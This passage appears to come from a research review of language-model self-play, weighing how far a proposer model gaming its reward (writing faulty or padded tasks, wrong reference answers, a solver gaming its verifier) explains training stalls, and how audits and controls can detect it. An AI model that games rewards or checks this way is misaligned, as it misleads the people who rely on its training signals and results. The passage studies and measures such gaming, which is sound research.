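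They then replaced the reward 1 − *s* with one that peaks when the solver succeeds half of the time, which favours easier tasks. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent. The new rule should have discouraged one of the exploits described earlier. With eight attempts, a task that the solver can only guess at, choosing blindly between four options, earns 0.48 on average under this rule, while an honest problem that the solver gets right half of the time earns 0.73. Under the old rule, they earned 0.65 and 0.50. If such guesses had been holding training back, accuracy should have risen. A difference of 2 per cent in small models is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that the difficulty reward was the main problem.

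### How could an experimenter tell the causes apart?

An independent audit of the tasks can expose a proposer that earns its reward with faulty questions or wrong answers, but the result depends heavily on the auditor. Dineen and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine the fifth-round questions within the rewarded range. It judged about 90 per cent of them well posed but agreed with the reference answer on only about 30 per cent. Li, Huang and colleagues used the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol on similar *R-Zero* questions, and it judged little more than a quarter valid. The two teams audited different runs, which could explain some of the difference, but a weaker judge may also overlook missing conditions. The disjunctions in Lean would have passed an audit of validity.

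Plotting the proposer's reward against progress on target problems would help show whether gaming is behind a stall. If the reward keeps rising while progress stalls, gaming is a likely cause. If the reward is close to zero, the solver may have become too predictable, or the tasks too easy. The plot can mislead when the solver collapses, as in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs, because a proposer rewarded for the solver's failures then scores well whatever it writes. The reward can also rise in a healthy run, as it did with Bailey and colleagues' full method, where the number of targets proved rose too.

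Surface statistics, such as a task's length, wording and number of clauses, can reveal padding and repeated templates. They revealed the disjunctions in Lean but not the repetition in *R-Zero*. They can also suggest gaming where there is none, because a task may grow longer for good reasons. When Dineen and colleagues blocked part of the vocabulary, the questions became substantially longer, and the larger solver learned more from them.

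An experimenter can test whether training the proposer does harm by freezing it and training only the solver. If the solver then keeps improving for longer, the trained proposer was probably at fault. But a frozen proposer can run out of hard tasks, as it did in Lean, and the benefit of training the proposer can then hide the harm from gaming. Freezing the proposer may also change the solver. Chae and colleagues found that entropy fell more slowly with a frozen proposer, probably because the two roles share one model, which then receives fewer updates. A third run, in which the proposer still trains but is rewarded only for validity, as in one of Wei and colleagues' software experiments, would help to separate these effects.

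The leak experiment by Pu and colleagues showed that a broad average score can hide a sharp fall on the kind of task that the solver practises, so that kind of task needs a separate test. A sharp fall on this test points to wrong labels or a solver that games its verifier. If the solver improves on this test but not on the target problems, the proposer's tasks are probably valid but irrelevant. The test misleads if the proposer writes it, because the solver may only have learned to handle the proposer's tricks.

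Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 points on average after five rounds of *R-Zero*. Its score on simple word problems rose by 4.7 points, while its score on AMC competition problems fell by 5.0, although the AMC scores varied a lot between runs.

### How much of the stalling does gaming explain?

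In Lean, where the evidence for gaming is clearest, the Guide raised the projected ceiling on the share of targets proved only from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent. Some of the remaining targets, about a third of the total, may be false, and the Guide may miss some exploits, but the gaming it prevents accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

Faulty tasks do much more damage when the answers come from the solver's own votes. Repairing invalid *R-Zero* questions restored most of the benefit of training on them. But a proposer can also write faulty questions because it lacks the skill to write sound ones, and nobody has measured how many of the faults the reward causes. Pu and colleagues' Python runs plateaued even with a strict filter, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability.

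Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all found that a trained proposer did better than a frozen one. If gaming were the main reason self-play stalled in these short experiments, the frozen proposer should usually have done better. In *CompassPlay*'s mathematics results, training only the solver did about as well as adding a proposer with a difficulty reward. Gaming may have reduced the benefit of training the proposer, but it didn't make that training clearly harmful.

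Gaming therefore looks like a real but minor cause of the stalling observed so far. Faulty labels, repetitive tasks and predictable solvers are better supported as major causes. The evidence for this is thin. Liu and colleagues followed one small model for nine rounds, Chae and colleagues studied one method at two sizes, and many of the other comparisons rely on a single run of each version. The disjunctions in Lean appeared in a much longer run than most of these, so gaming could explain more of the stalling in longer training runs.
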